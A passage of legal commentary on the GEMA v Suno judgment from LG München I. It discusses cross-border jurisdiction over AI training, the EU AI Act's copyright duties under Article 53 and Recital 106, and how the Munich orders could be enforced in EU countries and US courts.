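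A label might even be better placed than GEMA under Section 23, because Suno's objection that Section 131 excludes Section 23 does not apply to a label, which falls outside Section 131. If a higher court accepted Suno's view of both rules, a German label could bring a training claim in Munich but GEMA could not. That would be strange, since Section 131(2) is supposed to make enforcement easier for collecting societies, and it is a reason for a higher court to be cautious about calling Section 131 exclusive.

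Other countries have similar rules. Austria also allows suits where a foreign defendant has property, but not if the property is worth disproportionately less than the claim. So a songwriter could not sue there for millions on the basis of one unpaid subscription fee.

### Suing at home in France

French law is more favourable to claimants. Under Article 14 of the Civil Code, a French person can sue a foreigner in France even if the dispute has no other connection to the country. Although the article refers to contractual obligations, French courts apply it to almost all claims, including those for wrongful acts. They use it only where no ordinary rule gives a French court jurisdiction, as is the case for AI training in the United States.

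Article 6(2) of Brussels I bis allows anyone domiciled in a member state to use that state's national jurisdiction rules against a non-EU defendant, just as its citizens can. An Italian songwriter who lives in Paris can therefore rely on Article 14 of the French Civil Code to sue an American developer in France.

The Munich ruling on jurisdiction adds little for claimants in France. A French label, author or collecting society could probably sue over Suno's training in a French court without any special statute. Under Rome II, the court would then apply American law, so the claimant would need to hold the American rights and overcome fair use. The damages could cover the whole loss in the United States.

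Courts outside Europe are often unwilling to enforce a judgment under Article 14, because jurisdiction rests only on where the claimant comes from. Article 14 also does not apply to defendants based in the EU. The publishers and authors suing Meta in Paris could use it against the American parent company over training, but not against an Irish subsidiary.

### Why an EU-based developer may be better protected

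Two developers, one based in Massachusetts and the other in Dublin, might both train in the United States and offer the same service in Germany and France. Both could be sued in Germany over German infringements, in France over French ones, and at home over everything. But a German collecting society could also sue the Massachusetts company in Munich over its American training, and a French songwriter could probably do the same in France. Article 5 of Brussels I bis protects the Dublin company from both suits, because it lets claimants sue an EU-based company outside its home country only under the regulation's own rules.

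The difference is partly deliberate. Claimants who have to sue an Irish company in Dublin still get an EU court, which must hear the case and apply EU law where it is relevant. Member states kept their national rules for non-EU defendants because claimants might otherwise have no European court in which to sue an American company over training. As a result, a US developer can face a claim about the same conduct in several more courts than its Irish competitor.

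The protection affects only which court hears the case. An Irish court would apply the same American law to the training as the Munich judges did, and it could award any rights holder damages covering all countries. A developer that moved its seat to Dublin would avoid Section 131 for its later conduct, but labels and authors worldwide could then bring their training claims against it in a European court.

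The EU could also remove the difference by extending Brussels I bis to defendants from outside the EU. *Brüssel Ia extendenda est* (Lutzi and Wilke, 2022) examines what this would mean for the German courts. The European Commission proposed the extension in 2010, together with a fallback rule that would have allowed claimants to sue a non-EU defendant in a member state where it had property. The property could not be worth disproportionately little compared with the claim, and the dispute needed a sufficient connection with that state. The member states and the European Parliament did not adopt this part of the proposal. Under these rules, GEMA could not have used Section 131 for Suno's American training, and French claimants would lose Article 14, but both could still try to sue where the developer had enough property.

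## The EU AI Act's copyright duty for models trained abroad

An EU regulator may scrutinise how a developer trained its model even if no copyright owner can sue over the training in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of certain AI models offered in the EU to follow copyright rules, and a recital to the Act applies this requirement to models trained elsewhere. Suno tried to use the Act as a defence in Munich.

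### The two duties in Article 53

Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect reservations by which right holders exclude their works from text and data mining. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

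Recital 106, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, covers training abroad, which the article itself does not mention. According to the European Commission's published text, any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" of training. The aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. An American developer would therefore have to respect a German songwriter's reservation even if fair use allowed it to ignore the reservation at home.

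The European Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. According to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), providers that use material from the internet must name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the collection period and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

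Providers do not have to list individual works in their summaries of training content. GEMA might learn from a summary that a developer had used YouTube, but not whether it had copied "Rasputin". The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer right holders' questions about content from particular domains.

### The Code of Practice, the AI Office and the dates

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers who sign its copyright chapter promise to make their crawlers follow robots.txt, reduce the risk of infringing outputs, and let right holders submit complaints. They also promise not to circumvent effective technical protection measures when they crawl the web, which is hard to reconcile with stream-ripping from YouTube as Suno practised it.

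Not all providers have signed. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance with Article 53 whether or not a provider has done so. The duties take effect in stages:

- Since 2 August 2025, they have applied to newly released models.
- Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.
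- By 2 August 2027, models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply too.

Versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator would belong to the last group, because GEMA sued over them in January 2025. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left both copyright duties unchanged.

### Suno's argument that compliance is enough

Suno argued that Article 53(1)(c) determines the scope of the text and data mining exception, and that a provider who publishes the required summary does not need licences. It reasoned that these two duties make sense only if providers may sell models in the EU without licensing all the works involved. It also relied on the Commission's template, which includes a section on scraped data, and on the Code of Practice.

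LG München I noted that Article 53 took effect only after the infringement. That is enough to reject Suno's argument as it applies to the training and to GEMA's six recordings. It is a weaker reason to reject the argument against the injunction, which concerns future conduct, so the court needed the further reasons it gave in paragraphs 301 to 303.

The court found that Article 53(1)(c) refers to the existing copyright directive and does not change the scope of its exceptions. Under Recital 108, the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright. Under Recital 107, the summary of training content is meant to help right holders enforce their rights, but on Suno's reading, publishing it would leave them with no rights to enforce. The Code did not help Suno either, because its copyright chapter states that following the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

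The court's answer is convincing. Suno was right that the Act assumes some unlicensed training is lawful. That assumption comes from the text and data mining exception, which the Munich judges accepted for preparing training data, but it does not mean that a developer may keep recognisable songs in the finished model.

The court went too far in one of its replies, however. Suno complained that a narrow exception would unconstitutionally restrict a business model that EU and German law had approved. The judges answered in paragraph 305 that neither legal system recognises a business model in which a company may use other people's intellectual property free of charge for its own profit. But the exception does let commercial developers copy works without paying, as the judges had explained a few pages earlier. They gave a better answer in paragraph 307, repeating from their analysis of the American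 injunction that Suno could take a licence and that other providers' models would stay on the market.

### Is a music generator a general-purpose model?

Suno's argument assumed that Article 53 applied to its models. The judges rejected the argument without examining that assumption, which is doubtful.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a two-part test for identifying a general-purpose model. Training must have used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from text. The test does not mention music.

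The test is also only a guide. As Freshfields explains, a model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or enlarging images. A model below the threshold may count as general-purpose if it is general enough.

A model that generates only music probably falls outside Article 53, although the AI Office could take a different view. Language is a sign of generality because people can use it for many tasks, such as answering questions, translating or writing code, and a model that turns every request into a song does none of these. One could argue that Suno's generator does produce language, as audio, because it sings the lyrics that users enter. One could also argue that if a model that produces many kinds of pictures counts as general-purpose, a model that produces many kinds of music should too.

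If it does, the AI Office cannot require Suno to respect reservations under Article 53, and composers have to rely on copyright claims like GEMA's. Authors and news publishers are better placed, because the large language models trained on their texts are the clearest examples of general-purpose models.

### Does Recital 106 extend EU copyright to other countries?

Lawyers disagree about how the recital affects the models that Article 53 covers. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes the underlying conflict between copyright, which is territorial, and the AI Act, which regulates any model available to users in the EU.

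Before the Act was in force, Sookman (2024) reported one view from a conference of copyright lawyers. On this view, the policy duty expands the territorial reach of EU copyright, because developers must respect EU rules even when they copy works in a country where those rules would not normally apply.

The alternative is to read the recital as a condition for selling in the EU, much like a safety standard for imported toys. The EU does not run the foreign factory, but it can keep out toys that do not meet its standards. The two readings would have very different consequences for an American developer:

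| | EU copyright covers the training | Condition for the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Does copying in the US infringe copyright in EU countries? | It can | No |
| Who can act under EU law? | Copyright owners, in court | The AI Office |
| Does fair use help the developer? | No | Only against claims under US law |
| Possible consequences | Injunctions and damages | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |

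The wording of the Act favours the second reading. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) emphasises that recitals help to interpret the articles but lack their legal force, and that Article 53 contains nothing about effects outside the EU. *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules*, by the law firm Bristows, goes further and argues that Recital 106 appears to add a substantive requirement that the article does not contain. If that is right, even the market condition has a weak legal basis.

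Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that law does not normally cover copying in the United States. If the article is taken literally, a developer that trains only there could comply without respecting any European reservation of rights. Recital 106 is meant to prevent this, but it does so by making developers follow a rule that would not otherwise apply to them. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

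Freshfields' *The AI Act calling for global compliance with EU copyright* traces the Act's copyright provisions to the final negotiations, when lawmakers apparently wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in AI training. A condition for access to the EU market serves that purpose without making copying in the United States an infringement of German copyright.

Quintais explained in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) that the recital's statement about training abroad refers only to the duty to have a copyright policy, not to the duty to provide a training summary. This probably makes little difference, because a provider can describe its training data to the European public without having to make its copying abroad comply with EU law.

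Bristows identifies a more serious gap. Article 53 does not bind organisations that only compile training data, such as LAION, because they do not provide general-purpose models. These organisations make copies of their own, and if they work outside the EU, EU copyright law may not apply to those copies either.

The market-condition reading is more persuasive. Recital 108 leaves copyright enforcement as it was, and a recital to the AI Act cannot override the country-of-protection rule in Rome II. The Munich judgment is consistent with this reading because the court applied US law to the training, but it relied on Recitals 107 and 108 and did not interpret Recital 106. In *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, Milejska (2026) finds that the conflict between the EU's global ambitions and territorial copyright leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about the law.

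A condition for selling in the EU can still affect what developers do in America. Removing particular works from a finished model is hard, so a developer that wants to sell in Europe has to respect rights reservations under EU law before training begins, or train a separate model for Europe.

### The European Parliament's position

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its own summary. In paragraph 16, Parliament calls for territoriality to be interpreted so that EU copyright law applies to any generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Parliament also wants models that do not comply with that law to be barred from the market.

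The resolution is inconsistent about whether this requires new legislation. In paragraph 16, Parliament treats it as a matter of interpreting existing law and cites Recital 106 for support. But in the resolution's own Recital AH, Parliament says the territoriality principle "must be adapted" to AI training, as far as EU and international law permit. That adaptation would be unnecessary if EU copyright already covered training abroad.

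If lawmakers put paragraph 16 into practice, Suno could no longer rely on fair use for access to the EU market. It would lose an advantage over European competitors, who have to respect reservations when they train at home. Copying that was lawful where it happened could still keep a product out of the EU. If other countries adopted the same approach, a developer would have to satisfy the copyright law of every country where it offered its model.

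Parliament's proposals on evidence may be more useful to claimants. Parliament wants providers to publish a list of every protected work they used, wherever the training took place. If a provider did not meet its transparency obligations, courts would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. A provider that lost such a case would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs. The presumption could have helped Like Company against Google.

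The resolution has no immediate legal effect. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, calls it incoherent in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) and says it offers no clear path forward. COMMUNIA is particularly critical of the provisions on press and media content.

### What the Commission plans to do

Only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, and it has not proposed a rule on training abroad. Its reply to Parliament covers most of the resolution's main demands but not paragraph 16. The Commission is preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, including the text and data mining exception, and will consider whether right holders need more help getting information about training.

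The Commission is also finishing a study on a register of reservations that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works. Such a register could be useful for music because right holders could reserve their rights themselves, which would avoid disputes over whether a platform such as YouTube can do so for composers. Developers could check for a reservation wherever they found a recording.

The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported on 29 September that the Commission was asking right holders and AI providers about the use of protected content in AI. The consultation closed on 3 November.

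The Commission told Parliament that it expected the Court of Justice to clarify the text and data mining exception in the Like Company case. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice and leave the training questions unanswered, the Commission may have to complete its review without that guidance.

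## Enforcing the judgment against a US company, and the appeal

The AI Office can fine developers under the AI Act, but GEMA has to enforce its judgment itself. How much it can collect depends on where Suno has money and which foreign courts will help.

### What the court ordered

A German judgment begins with its operative part, the list of orders that the winning party can enforce. LG München I made these orders and set the security that GEMA must provide to enforce them before the judgment is final:

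| Order | Songs | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stop copying the songs in the United States to train a music model | Six | 150,000 euros |
| Stop storing them in such a model in Germany | Six | 150,000 euros |
| Stop communicating them to the public in Germany by offering such a model or an application that uses it | Six | 150,000 euros |
| Stop copying and communicating the altered versions in GEMA's six recordings | Six | 150,000 euros |
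| Disclose the extent of the infringements and the revenue from them | Four | 70,000 euros, including the next item |
| Declaration that Suno owes damages | Four | See above |
| Allow GEMA to publish the orders in a newspaper at Suno's expense | Not applicable | 10,000 euros |
| Pay 5,049.70 euros for GEMA's legal costs before the suit, and the costs of the case | Not applicable | 110 per cent of the sum GEMA collects |

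Each breach of a prohibition can cost Suno up to 250,000 euros. The court can also order up to six months' detention, which Suno's managers would serve.

The trade publication PPC Land notes that the information and damages orders cover only four songs and that the court dismissed the rest of the complaint. The orders leave out "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" because GEMA never asked for information or damages for them, not because it lost on them. Their third co-author had not signed an agreement with GEMA.

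Suno must disclose its acts in Germany since 1 July 2023. The disclosure order on training in the US has no start date, so it includes any copying in the first half of 2023, when Suno began collecting the recordings. PPC Land incorrectly gives 1 July 2023 as the start date for both.

The court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and the number and extent of the infringing acts. *KI-Urteil* (2026), the German music site laut.de's report on the ruling, incorrectly says that Suno must disclose its profits. The court understood "revenue" to include all of Suno's income, but it ordered disclosure only of income from the infringements. Suno sells subscriptions, not individual songs, so the parties may disagree about how much of its revenue comes from "Rasputin" or "Daddy Cool".

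The court has not set the amount of damages. GEMA must first use Suno's information to calculate its claim, and if Suno refuses to pay, GEMA will have to sue again.

The newspaper notice would fill a quarter of page 3 in the business section of a weekend *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Suno objected that the public already knew about the case. The judges allowed the notice because the ruling matters to every author whose works developers have used for training. GEMA may publish the notice only within six weeks after the judgment becomes final, so the purpose of the 10,000 euros of security for earlier enforcement is unclear.

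### What Suno may still do

The order on training in the US forbids Suno from copying the six songs again for training. It does not require Suno to delete the models it has already trained or to stop offering them to Americans. GEMA did not ask for any copies to be destroyed.

This limits the practical value of the most unusual part of the judgment. The court justified the American injunction partly by noting that the models were still running, but Suno can keep running them in the United States without making a new training copy. Suno would be at risk if it downloaded the songs again for a new model, or perhaps if it copied them from its own backups.

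GEMA had asked for the fourth prohibition, on altered versions, to cover acts "in Germany", but the operative part of the judgment omits those words. Read literally, the order could apply worldwide. The judges cannot have meant that, because they explained in paragraph 138 that this claim concerned acts in Germany, and a German civil court may not award more than the claimant requested.

The orders on training and storage refer to versions 3.5 and 4, but Suno cannot avoid them just by renumbering a model, because German courts extend an injunction to later conduct that is the same in substance. GEMA would still have to prove that a newer model contains the songs, and a model trained on different data might not contain them.

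To comply in Germany, Suno could take the model off German servers and block German users. A filter that rejects the original lyrics would be less certain to work, because it would leave the songs in the model and sound-alike lyrics might get past it.

### Enforcement in Germany before the judgment is final

German law lets a winning party enforce a judgment while an appeal is possible or pending. If GEMA stops Suno's service in Germany and a higher court then reverses the judgment, GEMA must compensate Suno for the resulting loss, even if GEMA was not at fault. Suno could recover that compensation from the security GEMA provides, which can be a bank guarantee.

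GEMA can choose which prohibitions to enforce. Enforcing all four would require security of 600,000 euros, while enforcing only the three about Germany would require 450,000 euros. GEMA has good reason to leave out the training prohibition for now, because that prohibition has the most uncertain legal basis and a breach would be difficult to prove. Suno risks a fine for breaching a prohibition only once GEMA has provided security for it or the judgment has become final.

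If Suno appeals, it can ask the appeal court to suspend enforcement. Courts usually weigh the appeal's chances against the harm to each side, and they often consider the security sufficient protection.

To obtain a fine, GEMA would have to apply to the Munich Regional Court I and prove that Suno was at fault for a breach. Any fine would go to the state, not to GEMA or the composers. If Suno refuses to provide the information, the court can use a separate procedure to impose penalties of up to 25,000 euros at a time until Suno complies.

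### The court's power ends at the border

In paragraph 129, the court distinguishes between adjudicating and enforcing. Under that distinction, its judges can find that Suno breached the order by copying songs in Massachusetts and fine it for doing so. But German officials cannot search Suno's computers, seize its bank account or arrest its managers in the United States.

GEMA could have a German court seize money that a German customer or payment company owes Suno, which would help it collect costs and, later, damages. If Suno has little property in Germany, the risk of repeated fines may be the most effective pressure for as long as Suno wants to serve German users.

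GEMA might also try to have German internet providers block Suno's website. German law allows this only as a last resort and only if it is proportionate. A court would probably hesitate to block a whole music generator over six songs, since most of what users make with it has nothing to do with those songs.

### Enforcement in other EU countries

Brussels I bis left jurisdiction over Suno to German law, but it governs enforcement of the judgment in other member states. Under Article 39, a judgment enforceable in one member state is enforceable in the others without a separate court declaration. This also applies to judgments against American companies and to judgments that are only provisionally enforceable, although a court in the state where enforcement is sought may pause it during an appeal.

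Article 45 allows the courts of other member states to refuse a judgment only on limited grounds, such as a clear conflict with public policy. They cannot review whether the Munich court had jurisdiction over a company like Suno. A French judge would have to accept the Munich court's reading of Section 131 even if the judge found it absurd. The regulation thus extends the effect of a German rule for collecting societies throughout the EU once a German court has applied it.

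Courts in other EU countries could also enforce a German fine. In *Realchemie v Bayer* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU enforcement rules covered fines a German court had imposed on a Dutch company for breaching an injunction in a patent dispute, even though the money went to the German state. Under Article 55 of Brussels I bis, the German court must first have finally determined the amount.

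The court's orders cover only acts in Germany and training in the United States, even if GEMA enforces the judgment elsewhere. GEMA could, for example, use the judgment to seize Suno's money in France, but not to stop Suno from offering its generator there. A claimant would need a judgment under French copyright law to stop the service in France.

If Suno owns an EU trade mark, GEMA could try to have it seized. When the owner has no seat or establishment in the EU, the Spanish courts handle the seizure, because the EU's trade mark office is in Alicante. GEMA could take its German judgment to those courts.

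The United Kingdom no longer belongs to this system. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which now applies between the UK and the EU, excludes intellectual property. For the same reason, the convention would not help GEMA in the United States even if the United States joined it.

### How American courts treat foreign judgments

The United States has no treaty with Germany on enforcing court judgments. American courts decide whether to recognise a German judgment under the law of their own state, and the result depends on what the German court ordered.

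Most US states have adopted one of two model laws on foreign money judgments, from 1962 and 2005. If a judgment meets the law's conditions, the winner can collect the money as if a local court had awarded it. Both model laws exclude fines and other penalties. A German fine against Suno would therefore be hard to collect in the United States, even though EU rules would allow it to be enforced in other EU countries.

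The model laws do not cover injunctions either. A judge can still respect a foreign injunction under comity, but has much more discretion to refuse. *Yahoo v LICRA* concerned a French court order requiring Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi objects or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo asked the American courts to declare the order unenforceable. A federal appeals court in California dismissed the request in 2006, but according to the leading opinion, it was extremely unlikely that any American court would enforce the penalty.

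Unlike the French order, the Munich order on training rests on American copyright law and concerns conduct in the United States. But enforcing it would still let a foreign court control an American company's conduct at home, and an American judge would probably want to apply the *eBay* test for injunctions independently.

GEMA therefore has very little to enforce in America so far. The declaration of liability does not award money, and the only fixed sum in the operative part is 5,049.70 euros plus interest. A German court will also set the costs of the case. GEMA would have more to enforce if it won a second judgment for a specific amount of damages.

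### Viewfinder: fair use as public policy

*Sarl Louis Feraud v Viewfinder* (2007) is the most useful American precedent for such a damages judgment. Viewfinder was a New York company that published photographs of fashion shows online. Two French fashion houses sued it in Paris for copying their dress designs. Viewfinder did not respond, and the French court ordered it to remove the photographs and pay each house 500,000 francs. The court also set a penalty of 50,000 francs for each day of delay.

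The fashion houses tried to enforce the judgment in New York. A trial judge refused because he thought the judgment violated the free speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The federal appeals court set aside his decision and sent the case back.

The court held that a difference between the two countries' copyright laws was not enough to refuse recognition, so the French judgment was not contrary to public policy merely because American law gave dress designs less protection. Fair use was more important because it helps protect free speech within copyright law. The trial judge had to decide whether Viewfinder's photographs would have been fair use in the United States and, if so, whether French law offered comparable protection for speech.

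This reasoning should help GEMA enforce any damages for training in the US. Because the Munich judges applied fair use, Suno could not easily argue that they denied it comparable protection. Suno could argue that they misapplied the defence, for example by overlooking the Supreme Court's comments on bad faith in *Google v. Oracle*. American courts do not normally refuse to enforce a foreign judgment just because it contains a legal mistake, but a judge might look more closely when the mistake concerns an American defence with a constitutional role.

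Damages for acts in Germany raise a different problem, because German copyright law has specific exceptions but no general fair use defence. Under *Viewfinder*, an American court might ask whether storing the model or producing the recordings would have been fair use in the United States. GEMA has a good argument against fair use for recordings that closely follow a song's melody and compete for the same listeners. That argument is harder to make for the model on the German servers, because the copying takes place inside a system that also makes new music.

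American courts can recognise part of a foreign judgment, so GEMA would benefit from a damages judgment that awarded a separate amount for each act. An objection to the damages for the model would then not necessarily stop GEMA from collecting the rest.

### Massachusetts and Delaware

The court in *Viewfinder* applied New York law, but GEMA would probably go first to Massachusetts, where Suno has its headquarters. Massachusetts has long had its own version of the 1962 model law, in section 23A of chapter 235 of its General Laws. That statute covers a foreign money judgment that is enforceable in the country where it was issued, even during an appeal, but the American court may wait for the appeal to end.

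Suno could raise several objections under that law, including public policy and the foreign court's lack of jurisdiction over the defendant. An American judge could therefore review the Munich court's jurisdiction, which a French judge could not. Suno's service to German users should be enough to establish jurisdiction over the claims about its acts in Germany. The training claim is less secure because the copying happened in the United States and, by American standards, a court usually needs jurisdiction over each claim. GEMA could answer that the two sets of claims overlap and that Suno defended itself on the merits. Suno could reply that it had objected to jurisdiction over the training claim from the start.

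Massachusetts also requires reciprocity, so German courts must be willing to recognise Massachusetts judgments. This should not be a serious obstacle, as German courts regularly recognise American money judgments, though generally not punitive damages.

The Freelance describes Suno as a Delaware company. Suno may be registered in Delaware and have its headquarters in Massachusetts. Delaware uses the newer model law, without a reciprocity requirement. GEMA could seek recognition there and then try to enforce the Delaware judgment in Massachusetts, since American states must generally respect one another's judgments.

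### Other help from American courts

American courts could help GEMA obtain evidence even if they refused to enforce the injunction. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court can order a person or company in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign case. GEMA could ask for this if it needed proof of new copying or of Suno's revenue. The judge might refuse if the German court could order Suno to produce the same information, but that order would be of little use if Suno ignored it.

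GEMA could also bring a new copyright suit in Massachusetts. That would give it an order that American officials could enforce, but it would have to argue fair use again. It could ask the American judge to treat the Munich findings as binding on Suno, though Suno would repeat its objections to jurisdiction and public policy.

The three-year limit for American copyright suits restricts this option. Many courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. GEMA apparently knew of these infringements by September 2024, when it signed the first supplementary agreement, so it would probably have to sue over the original copying by September 2027. If courts counted from the copying itself, some claims would already be too late. GEMA could therefore lose the chance to sue in the US if it waits for the German appeals to finish.

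In GEMA's statement on the ruling, its general counsel, Kai Welp, said that GEMA needs support from European lawmakers to assert its rights effectively. He worried that AI companies would move to countries that do not respect copyright. His cautious view is closer to GEMA's actual position than Ralf Weigand's claim about enforcement in the United States.

### Suno's appeal and conduct since July 2026

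It is not clear whether Suno filed the appeal it was considering on the day of the ruling. PPC Land's article calls the decision both "a final judgment" and "not final". The confusion comes from the German heading, *Endurteil*, which means a judgment that ends the case in that court but that a party can still appeal.

The deadline to appeal has probably passed. It falls one month after the court serves the full judgment on a party's lawyers. According to PPC Land, an English translation of the full text was circulating on 3 August, so the court probably served the judgment that month. If so, the case is now either before the Munich Court of Appeals or final. A quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* would be a clear sign that it had become final.

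It is also unclear whether GEMA has provided security or started enforcement, or whether the parties have negotiated a licence. The only reported step resembling compliance came before the judgment, when Suno told the court in April that it no longer kept model weights on German servers. Suno has since released newer models, but that does not show it removed GEMA's songs from them.

An appeal could remove the order on American training and leave the three German prohibitions in place. The Munich Court of Appeals can review whether the first court had international jurisdiction and applied fair use correctly. It is also handling OpenAI's appeal, so it may rule on whether a model's parameters can be a copy before it reaches that question in Suno's case.

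On a further appeal, the Federal Court of Justice could decide whether Section 131 covers acts abroad, because that is a question of German law. But it does not normally review how lower courts interpret foreign law, only whether they researched it properly. The Munich Court of Appeals would therefore probably make the final decision in Germany on whether Suno's training was fair use. The Federal Court of Justice could still send the case back if it thought the Munich judges should have consulted an expert on American law.
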